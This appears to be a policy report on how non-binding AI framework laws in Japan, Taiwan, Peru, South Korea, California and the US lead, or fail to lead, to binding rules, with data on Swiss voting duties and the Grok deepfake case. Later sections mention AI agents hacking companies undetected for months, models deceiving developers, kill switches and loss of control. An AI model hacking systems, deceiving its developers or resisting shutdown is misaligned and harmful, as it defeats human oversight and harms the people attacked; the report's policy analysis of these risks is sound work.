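The duty to vote was associated with turnout 10.2 percentage points higher when each canton counted equally. When Funk weighted the cantons by population, the figure fell to 6.1 points and was only weakly significant. The convenience of postal voting was worth far more than a franc to voters, yet it had no detectable effect on turnout. Funk concluded that the duty worked as a moral message, since people who didn't respond to a large change in convenience were unlikely to respond to a tiny fine.

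The average hides large differences among the four cantons that dropped the duty:

| Canton | Effect of the duty, in points of turnout | Weighted by population | Allowing each canton its own trend (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 18.4 | 16.5 | 14.3 |
| St. Gallen | 10.7 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Thurgau | 7.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Zurich | 1.5 | 0.7 | −5.7 |

Only Aargau shows a large effect in every version. In St. Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before the canton ended the duty to vote, so the decline may have caused the repeal. But the last column is a strict test, because the separate trends absorb nearly all the variation that could reveal an effect. Zurich had raised its fine from one franc to ten, and Funk suspects that some citizens then felt they could pay for the right to stay home.

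These laws also had some enforcement. The yearly bill reminded people of the duty, and the officials who collected the fines knew who had not voted. The study measures what happened when cantons removed a duty, and adding one may have a smaller effect.

Aargau's turnout was around 80% before the change, compared with 40% to 50% in the other three cantons. This suggests that a legal principle does more to preserve a common practice than to create one. For AI, legislators might therefore gain more by writing into law a safety practice that most developers already follow than one that few do. Companies also weigh costs more systematically than voters and have no conscience, but their employees do, and a safety team may win an internal argument more easily if it can cite a statute.

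### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's law began as a compromise. In December 2024 the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group recommended limiting legal rules to matters that companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). They also recommended creating a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information, and advised officials to keep examining whether the rules were adequate.

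Parliament passed the act on May 28, 2025, without monetary penalties, as White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* reports. The main provisions appear in the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025):

| Article | Who must act | What the article provides |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Try to use AI actively, and cooperate with government measures |
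| 8 | Citizens | Try to learn about AI and cooperate with government measures |
| 13 | National government | Write guidelines in line with international norms |
| 16 | National government | Study AI, analyze cases in which it harms people's rights, and give guidance and advice |
| 18 | National government | Adopt a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet must approve |
| 19–24 | The cabinet | Run an AI Strategic Headquarters, with the prime minister as chair and every other minister as a member |
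| 25 | The headquarters | Request materials and explanations from public bodies, and cooperation from others when particularly necessary |
| Supplementary article 2 | National government | Review the act and take any measures the review shows to be necessary |

Under Article 7, businesses are "to endeavor" to use AI but "must cooperate" with the government. Nobody can enforce the duty to cooperate, although it is worded as a mandate. Article 16 directs the government to conduct studies but doesn't give officials the right to enter an office, demand documents or order a company to change a product. Officials therefore have to rely on public information and whatever companies choose to share.

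Lawyers differ on whether the Japanese government can publicly shame a company. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that the government may publicly disclose relevant information. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) notes that policymakers had discussed naming uncooperative businesses but had no formal mechanism for doing so. Article 16 allows "other necessary measures," which could cover publicity, but it does not mention naming companies.

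The government has carried out the duties the act placed on it. The headquarters adopted guidelines on December 19, 2025, and the cabinet approved the first basic plan four days later, according to the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The second plan followed in July 2026 because the technology had changed quickly. An internal AI service called GENAI is now available to 180,000 government employees. The plan also promises more technical staff for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that evaluates AI models.

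This progress is mostly in promotion and state capacity, and it did not require companies to change anything. Article 16 is the better test of the act's influence on companies.

### What companies did

The government began its first Article 16 studies before it had set up the headquarters. *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, summarizes the results on sexual deepfakes and on AI in hiring. Researchers checked about 50 web apps that people had reportedly used to make sexual deepfakes, and found that only a few could still make them. The others had broken their cloud hosts' terms of service, and the hosts had suspended them or urged their operators to disable the feature.

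So conduct had changed, but because the hosts had enforced their own contracts. The study also found at least 10,000 downloadable image and video apps, some of which could make sexual deepfakes, with instructions simple enough for middle school students to follow. The hosts could not solve this larger problem, because a downloaded app keeps working after its host removes it.

The hiring study found no serious problems. The main developers of hiring software told officials that they already took steps to ensure fairness and transparency, though officials warned that newer products might lack such safeguards. The study relied on interviews with several companies, which had a reason to describe their products favorably.

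A more public case began over the New Year, when users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements. On January 16, 2026, the AI strategy minister, Kimi Onoda, said the company had not replied, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She said the government would consider legal measures if the situation did not improve. Bernama reported that the next step might be formal guidance under the AI law.

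By then, revealing images already made up a smaller share of Grok's output on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 images Grok made there from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14 the share was below 10%. Grok's separate app and website still produced far more explicit images than the version on X.

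| January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK media regulator, contacts X and gives it until January 9 to explain its safeguards |
| 10–11 | Indonesia temporarily blocks Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 13–14 | The share of images showing people in minimal clothing is below 10% |
| 14 | xAI, Grok's developer, announces limits on editing images of real people |
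| 16 | Japan discloses its request and says X has not replied |

The British and Indonesian dates come from National Technology News' *Japan 'launches government probe' into Grok*, and the date of xAI's announcement comes from The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The order of events gives little reason to credit Japan's request for the improvement. The Cabinet Office may have written to X some days before Onoda spoke, but X had much more to lose in other countries. Cress and McMahon's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (2026) explains that Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reports that Malaysia and the Philippines had also restricted access. Japan may have benefited from penalties in other countries' laws.

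In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group gave some evidence that requests alone had failed. It wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with studies under Article 16, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The group did not name the businesses or the studies, so it is unclear whether X was one of the businesses or whether refusal was common.

### Japan adds penalties

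The working group first met on October 28, 2026 and had an outline of new legislation by November 18. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. It would cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. The government could issue recommendations and orders.

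Under the proposal, a company that neglected safety would face penalties only if it then refused to report or disobeyed an order. The working group wanted to avoid punishing AI development or use as such, and it said the government's basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change.

Companies disagreed about how far regulation should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose pre-release requirements. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, wanted the law to cover services run from abroad, since otherwise the burden would fall on companies that took precautions in Japan.

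That last concern explains a weakness in any system of requests. Only the companies that cooperate bear the costs of answering officials. If the laboratory results hold for businesses, those companies could also become less willing to continue when they learn that competitors are refusing.

On November 27 the Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill to add penalties to the country's AI law, which officials intend to submit to parliament (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies that disobeyed orders could pay up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could go to prison for up to a year. An earlier outline, from November 18, gave no amounts, and parliament could still change them.

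### Taiwan, Peru and South Korea

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025. The act lists principles such as human autonomy, privacy, transparency and accountability, but sets no fines for companies. It mainly places duties on the government. Ministries must review the laws they administer and bring them into line with the act, and the digital ministry must develop a way of classifying AI risks.

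This design could produce binding rules without a general AI regulator, because a health or banking authority can amend rules that already carry penalties. But a ministry may review its laws and decide that nothing needs to change, or never finish the review. After the 2019 US order on AI leadership, for example, few agencies published the regulatory plans it required. Japan asks even less of its ministries. In its second basic plan, the government promises a mechanism to encourage them to review their AI rules voluntarily.

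Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023 to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. The law set out general principles and made a secretariat under the prime minister's office responsible for AI policy. In September 2025 the executive issued detailed regulations by decree. They sort AI systems by risk, prohibit some uses, and require transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. They apply to both companies and the government, and take effect over several years on a schedule that varies by sector. Enforcement relies largely on existing authorities, such as consumer and data protection agencies.

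Peru's law would have counted as non-binding in 2023, but two years later a regulation had added binding duties without another vote in Congress. A company might argue that strict duties go beyond a law written to promote AI, because Peru's constitution does not let a regulation contradict or distort the statute it implements.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar name to Taiwan's but imposes duties on companies. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, manage the risks of high-impact systems, and take safety measures for the largest models. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. The science ministry can investigate violations and order a company to correct them.

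The act allows fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order. Most of the safety duties therefore lead to a fine only after a company defies an order, as in Japan's draft, which would set a maximum fine about 30 times as high. The South Korean government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

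| | Japan | Taiwan | Peru | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | May 2025 | December 2025 | July 2023 | December 2024 |
| Duties on companies | Cooperate with the government | No enforceable duties | Risk-based rules, added by decree in 2025 | Notice, risk management and safety measures |
| Who fills in the details | The headquarters, through guidelines | Each ministry | The executive, by decree | The executive, by decree |
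| Penalties for companies | None, but a draft bill adds them | None | Mostly under other laws | Up to 30 million won |

A $20,000 fine means little to a large AI company. But South Korea's law also lets officials order a company to act before any fine, whereas Japan's officials could only repeat their request. A court can confirm that a company that refuses a South Korean order has broken the law.

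Companies in countries whose framework laws carry no penalties are still subject to other statutes. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examines South Korea's act alongside the country's privacy, network and product liability laws. Drawing on more than 40 documents from several jurisdictions, it finds that a single AI decision can violate several regulations at once. However, older laws may miss harms that lawmakers did not foresee.

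### When a framework law leads to binding rules

Japan moved from principles to draft penalties in 18 months, which is fast for any legislature. Its act contained a review clause and created a permanent body of ministers to act on the review. The panel behind the act had also said that binding rules were appropriate where voluntary action could not be expected. When some businesses did not cooperate with the studies, officials could cite their refusal as evidence that this test had been met. Without such a test, supporters of a framework law can treat every failure as a reason to give voluntary measures more time.

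The review clause set no date, which weakened it. Outside events probably mattered more than the clause. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the working group pointed to growing fears during 2026 that people would use AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. The group also noted that the European Union and California already imposed duties on AI developers. Those laws had lowered the cost of complying with a Japanese mandate, since the same companies were already keeping similar records for other governments.

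These pressures might have led Japan to pass binding rules even without the 2025 act. But the government would have had to argue about whether companies would cooperate voluntarily, and it would have had no ministry-level body for AI. The act most plausibly shortened the process. There is little sign that it prevented a stricter law, because the panel had asked for a light one from the beginning.

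For other harms, Japan's framework may stand in place of binding rules for much longer. The working group proposed new duties only for severe risks, such as cyberattacks, terrorism and dangerous unexpected behavior by AI systems, and would leave everything else to existing laws and guidelines. The duties would not cover unfair hiring software or sexual deepfakes, which were the subject of the government's first study and of its dispute with X. The government continues to rely on requests for such harms.

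Peru shows why delegated power is useful, because officials there could add duties without waiting for a busy legislature to return to the subject. The effect of Taiwan's act depends on how many ministries amend their rules. Counting those amendments, and how many of them bind private companies, would show whether the act's principles are turning into law. A framework law is more likely to replace regulation where no official can write rules, no review is due, and ministers can answer each new demand by pointing to existing principles.

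### Whether Japan's approach would work elsewhere

Japanese ministries have long used administrative guidance, in which a ministry asks a company to do something without ordering it. Critics of framework laws often argue that this guidance works because of Japanese institutions and would fail in a country where companies expect to fight regulators in court. If so, other governments could learn little from even strong results in Japan.

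The objection is partly right. Japanese guidance traditionally drew its force from long relationships, in which the same ministry might also grant a company's licenses, pay it subsidies or buy its products. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 restricted that pressure by forbidding officials to punish a company for declining to follow guidance. A foreign AI developer with few ties to a ministry has less to lose by ignoring its guidance, whatever the customs of the developer's own country.

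The available evidence suggests that the tradition did not fully carry over to AI even in Japan. X had not answered the Cabinet Office by the time Onoda spoke, and some businesses did not cooperate with the studies. The developers of hiring software who did talk to officials risked little by doing so. Japan's experience therefore does not show that other countries lack something that makes principles effective in Japan.

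Laws without serious penalties can influence behavior outside Japan too. Swiss citizens responded to a duty to vote backed by a token fine, at least in Aargau. Governments everywhere also buy software and hand out subsidies, which can give companies a reason to cooperate. Other countries could most easily copy Japan's review clause and its record of who cooperated. A government could strengthen that record by publishing how many companies it asked for information and how many refused, which would also discourage refusals.

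## What this means for governing frontier AI

Japan's working group wanted to keep relying on requests for most AI but proposed orders and penalties for developers of highly capable systems. Other governments face a similar choice about frontier AI. A few companies hold most of the evidence about these models, so a task force that can only invite witnesses will learn what those companies choose to share. Some harms that worry officials, such as a large cyberattack, could also be severe the first time they happen. Laws that place no duty on companies can still meet some of a government's needs.

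### What a government needs

A government needs people who can test frontier models, and it needs secure access to those models. Access must be secure because testers often want a version that the public cannot use, such as one with its safeguards switched off, and a thief could do serious damage with it. The government also needs a place to receive incident reports and the authority to act on what it learns.

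| Need | What a law without private mandates can supply | What takes a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Salaries, training and computers for running tests | Nothing in principle, though a duty to undergo audits would create paid work for private evaluators |
| Secure access to models | Protected facilities, and agreements with willing developers | A right to test a model when its developer refuses |
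| A place to receive incident reports | An office, a form and staff to read what arrives | A duty to report |
| Authority to act | Conditions on the AI that the government buys | Orders to fix, delay or shut down a model |

The UK AI Security Institute has gone furthest without mandates. Ministers founded it in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes its tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, a kind of access few outsiders get. But a developer can refuse the institute's next request, and the institute has no power of its own to stop a release.

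State task forces contribute much less. They have no means of testing a model, and none of the 18 reports that Migineishvili and colleagues read mentioned AI systems that pursue their own goals.

Evaluators are the easiest of the four to supply without a mandate, and legislators may need them soon. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A legislature can pay to train evaluators years before it requires any company to hire one.

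### California's vetoed bill and the working group

California is the best test of whether studying frontier AI leads to binding rules. In 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to safeguard against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them.

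Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of their use. He thought that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading.

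That month Newsom asked three research leaders to advise him on safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. When their report came out, he thanked the experts who had answered "my call" (Governor of California, 2025). No statute created the group, so its success is evidence about studies in general and only indirect evidence about non-binding laws.

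The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and finished on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill.

The group started from what an earlier international report had called the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts early on limited evidence may impose useless rules, but one that waits may act too late. The group proposed a "trust but verify" approach, with laws that produce evidence by making companies disclose what they know and letting outsiders check it.

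The group supported its case partly with history. Tobacco companies suppressed research on their products, and oil companies did not fully share their internal forecasts of climate change. The group found AI companies secretive, though it did not accuse them of similar motives. On a 2024 transparency index, the major developers averaged 34% for disclosure about training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for their models' effects on society.

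The group also argued that evidence isn't limited to harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could cause extensive damage.

### What legislators enacted

Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, Senate Bill 53, in early 2025. About a month after the final report, he amended it to incorporate the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto and 104 days after the report.

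The law covers "frontier developers," who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. The table compares the group's advice with the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| The group's advice | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model | Any minimum standard for the framework |
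| Disclose security practices | The framework describes how the developer protects unreleased models from theft | Any minimum standard for security |
| Protect whistleblowers | Developers may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Employees in other jobs, who have only the state's general protections |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect evaluators legally | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators | A duty to use one, and the legal protection |
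| Collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| Use thresholds that can change | The state's technology department recommends new definitions every year from 2027 | Power to change them without the legislature |
| Disclose where training data comes from | Nothing | The whole subject, though a separate 2024 law requires some disclosure |

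The match is close on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports, and weakest on verification, which was part of the group's slogan. A developer writes its own framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow it, but a developer that promises little can comply easily. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties.

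The definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer whose model broke into another company's network and stole data would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic, if someone died or was injured after the developer lost control of the model, or if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

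### How much the report mattered

Influence is better documented here than for any state task force. The act's findings credit the working group with "sound principles for policy." A California Legislature analysis says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

But most of these measures did not originate with the group. Wiener's 2025 bill protected whistleblowers before the group had published its draft, and SB 1047 had included safety plans and incident reports. By 2025 the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the act notes. Writing a common practice into law is a modest step, though the Swiss voting laws suggest that laws may work best when they do this.

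The report also didn't resolve Newsom's main objection. He had criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by size, yet he signed a law that selects models by computing power and developers by revenue. The group had called such thresholds imperfect but necessary. Newsom probably cared more about the new bill's lighter duties than about any finding on thresholds.

The most plausible account of the group's role, based on Tama's research on commissions, is that it let a governor who had rejected one bill sign another without seeming to reverse himself. The executive had appointed the group and its members kept to a narrow subject, which met two of Tama's three conditions for influence. Most importantly, the group advised the official whose signature the bill needed. Connecticut's working group lacked this advantage because the governor there opposed its leader's bill. A legislature that orders its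 own study gets advice for itself and may still face a reluctant governor.

The study caused little delay in California, since the veto had already stopped the stronger bill, SB 1047. That bill would have taken effect in January 2025, and SB 53 took effect a year later. California lost more in substance than in time, because SB 53 did not create an oversight board or require developers to be able to shut their models down.

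### The return of the stronger ideas

By September 2026 Newsom had changed his mind about some of what SB 53 left out. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited reports of people trying to make biological weapons with AI, and of AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to assess four changes to the law:

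- audits by independent organizations working inside developers' labs;
- independent checks of the safety documents that developers file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular tests to make sure it works;
- a broader definition of the incidents that developers must report.

The agency met the deadline by responding 59 days after the order. It consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office, and it recommended more than the order had mentioned. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations, under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing from training through deployment. The state could also order a model shut down in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without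 human input.

None of this is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In September 2026, though, Newsom did sign a law on certifying independent organizations to check AI systems for safety, the arrangement that Virginia's legislators chose to study. A second law creates a registry of AI auditors. The certification rules are due by May 2027, so the state is lining up evaluators before deciding whether to make companies use them.

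### CalCompute, a study inside a binding law

One clause of SB 53 would also count as a non-binding law on its own. It orders a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, and to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The report must cover the state's existing computing resources, the cost of building CalCompute, possible funding, and rules on who may use it. The members would serve without pay, and the consortium would dissolve after reporting.

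The CalCompute clause takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. SB 1047 had included the same consortium on the same condition, with a report due a year earlier, according to the bill tracker Legiplex. The current clause's condition was not met, because the state left CalCompute out of its budget during a review in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). A California state register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still lists the report as due in January, but the duty has no legal force without an appropriation.

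An independent group then formed its own consortium with the agency's approval. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that his colleagues "had all the connections and network" to do so. Researchers from seven California universities are taking part and expect to report by January 1. The volunteers may well produce a useful survey of the state's computers. But SB 53 reserved three seats for labor representatives appointed by the Assembly speaker and three for public-interest representatives appointed by a Senate committee, and a self-organized group does not have to follow that balance.

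The companies' duties under SB 53 took effect on schedule, while the state's own project, a public computing cluster, went unfunded. A likely reason is that the disclosure mandate costs the state little, because companies do most of the work, whereas the cluster needs public money from the start.

CalCompute could help with two of the four needs, evaluators and access. According to StateScoop, the agency's November report proposed that independent researchers use it to test advanced AI systems, with funding from a surcharge on the fees developers pay to verification organizations. The surcharge would give the project funding outside the annual budget, but only if enough developers pay for verification.

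### The Pentagon, the White House and the United Nations

Congress has ordered one study of very advanced AI. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) covers systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood to mean AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks. The committee must forecast how such systems will develop, study what adversaries may do with them, and plan how humans could override them.

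The committee must meet at least every three months, report to Congress's defense committees by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part of its report. The section expires at the end of 2027. It doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's meetings, so the report will be the public's first good chance to judge the committee's work. Most of the members the section names are senior defense officials, but the secretary can add representatives of defense innovation centers, who could include people from companies and universities. The committee can shape how the military uses AI, but the section gives it no power over developers.

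The White House has relied on commitments from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). The accord is voluntary and is not a law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards exist.

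The accord asks for more than SB 53 does on outside audits, but nobody can compel a company to comply. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but that route would be slow and uncertain. Company founders at a San Francisco technology event welcomed the hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Newsom compared the approach to a fox guarding a henhouse. The names of the auditors and the standards due in January will be early evidence of which view is more accurate.

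The federal government has some power to govern frontier AI without new legislation. Brennen notes that by July 2026 the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national security grounds, even as it opposed state rules for such models. However, companies and the public cannot easily predict when officials will use this power.

In Resolution 79/325 (2025), the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose mandate is closer to pure study. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They publish an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which must inform policy without prescribing any. The panel does not cover military uses of AI. Member states discuss AI governance at a separate yearly meeting.

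A panel like this can save small countries from assessing the science on their own, and its members can identify a risk that each national government would rather leave to the others. But it has no right to information from developers, so its summaries will depend on published research and what companies disclose under laws such as SB 53.

### How fast studies and AI move

State studies and AI capabilities have recently moved at these speeds:

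| What changed | Time |
|---|---|
| Washington State's task force went from first meeting to final report | About 23 months |
| California's working group went from the governor's request to final report | About 9 months |
| California's agency recommended changes to its AI safety laws | 59 days |
| The best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months, to September 2026 |
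| AI models went from first beating the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to beating its hardest | About 8 months, to December 2026 |

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the FrontierMath score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The organizers had revised the problems since launch, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the revisions cannot explain most of the 90-point rise.

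The institute's test networks imitate those of a company under attack. The first was small and poorly defended, and the hardest was well secured, with no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models broke into the hardest network without human help in every run they completed, though nobody was defending it and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The December result is also more relevant to policy than a mathematics score because it concerns an ability that governments specifically worry about.

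A 23-month study can still be useful, because its conclusions go out of date only to the extent that they depend on what AI can do at the time. In the California group's June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues placed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing, and noted that some of the evidence had grown since their March draft. Fifteen months later the governor was citing actual hacking by AI agents. Their advice to collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, by contrast, was at least as useful in late 2026 as when they wrote it.

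A legislature should therefore ask a temporary body to design institutions, and leave measuring AI capabilities to people who do it continuously. California's 59-day study also suggests that a study's speed depends partly on how it is set up. The agency had permanent staff, an earlier report to build on and a short list of specific questions.

### Study first or build first

Supporters of studying first can point out that early rules are hard to change. The California group described how technical choices made at the beginning of the internet persisted long after their risks were known. Thresholds in AI rules can also become outdated. Developers used to improve models mostly by using more computing power in training. By 2025 they were also getting better results by letting models use more computing power while answering, and a given level of performance took less computing power to reach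 in training. As a result, a rule that counts only training operations captures less of what makes a model dangerous than it would have a few years earlier.

A regulator with powers but no expertise is also a problem. If its staff cannot run their own tests, they will have to accept a developer's account of its own model, and their approval may reassure the public more than it should. Newsom raised this worry about SB 1047, and it fits Edelman's account of symbolic reassurance. California's experience also offers a political argument for doing a study first, since a bill passed there after the study when an earlier one had failed.

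People who would build first can answer that the hacking incidents, rather than California's study, produced most of the evidence that changed officials' minds. By November 2026 a state agency was recommending emergency shutdown powers, two years after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom could fairly reply that the evidence in 2024 was much weaker. But a standing board with access to the models might have found some of the warning signs earlier, and it would have had staff in place when the incidents became public. The earlier calculation about delay also favors building first if harm grows as models become more capable.

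The people closest to SB 53 defend a middle course. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own risk management, and in doing so produce evidence for later laws. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so he is partly assessing his own advice. The 2026 report still lists serious unfinished work: California needs a stronger system of evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. Officials must also decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first.

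States must compete with the companies they regulate for a small number of specialists, as the report's list of contributors suggests. Since working on the report, Michael Chen has joined California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI.

On balance, the case for acting before commissioning a study is stronger for powers to obtain information. A duty to report incidents or admit evaluators is a fairly light burden on developers, legislators can repeal it if it proves useless, and later studies will lack evidence without it. Studying first makes more sense for powers that could do great damage if officials misuse them, such as requiring approval before release or capping automated research. Even then, a permanent body that already has access to the models could do the study in months.

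SB 53 will soon test this view. From January 1, 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the first summary includes almost no incidents despite a year of publicly known hacking by AI agents, the reporting definition is probably too narrow. If it includes incidents that the press missed, the law will have produced evidence that a task force could not have collected.

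### What the bills in Congress would add

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Congress has not enacted any of them.

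Congress could create the regulator and the evaluators with an ordinary spending bill and no mandate on private companies, much as the UK did by administrative decision. Only binding law can add the power to block a model. That power would also strengthen the evaluators, because a developer that refused to cooperate would risk losing the right to release its product.

Beyond that, the proposals differ in how much they would require of developers:

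- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Without them, officials would have to decide case by case which models were dangerous, and developers would have less warning of what to avoid.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This puts the burden of delay on the developer, who cannot sell the model while officials are still deciding. It also makes a shortage of evaluators much more costly, since a small staff could hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones.
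- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties in ways nobody intended, and the government could require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would most directly fill all the gaps in the list of needs, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after passage. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 5% to nearly perfect in less time than that. A long lead time is hard to avoid when a regulator has to hire specialists, write rules and build secure facilities from scratch. Congress could shorten the delay by paying for staff and facilities now, while it debates the mandates.
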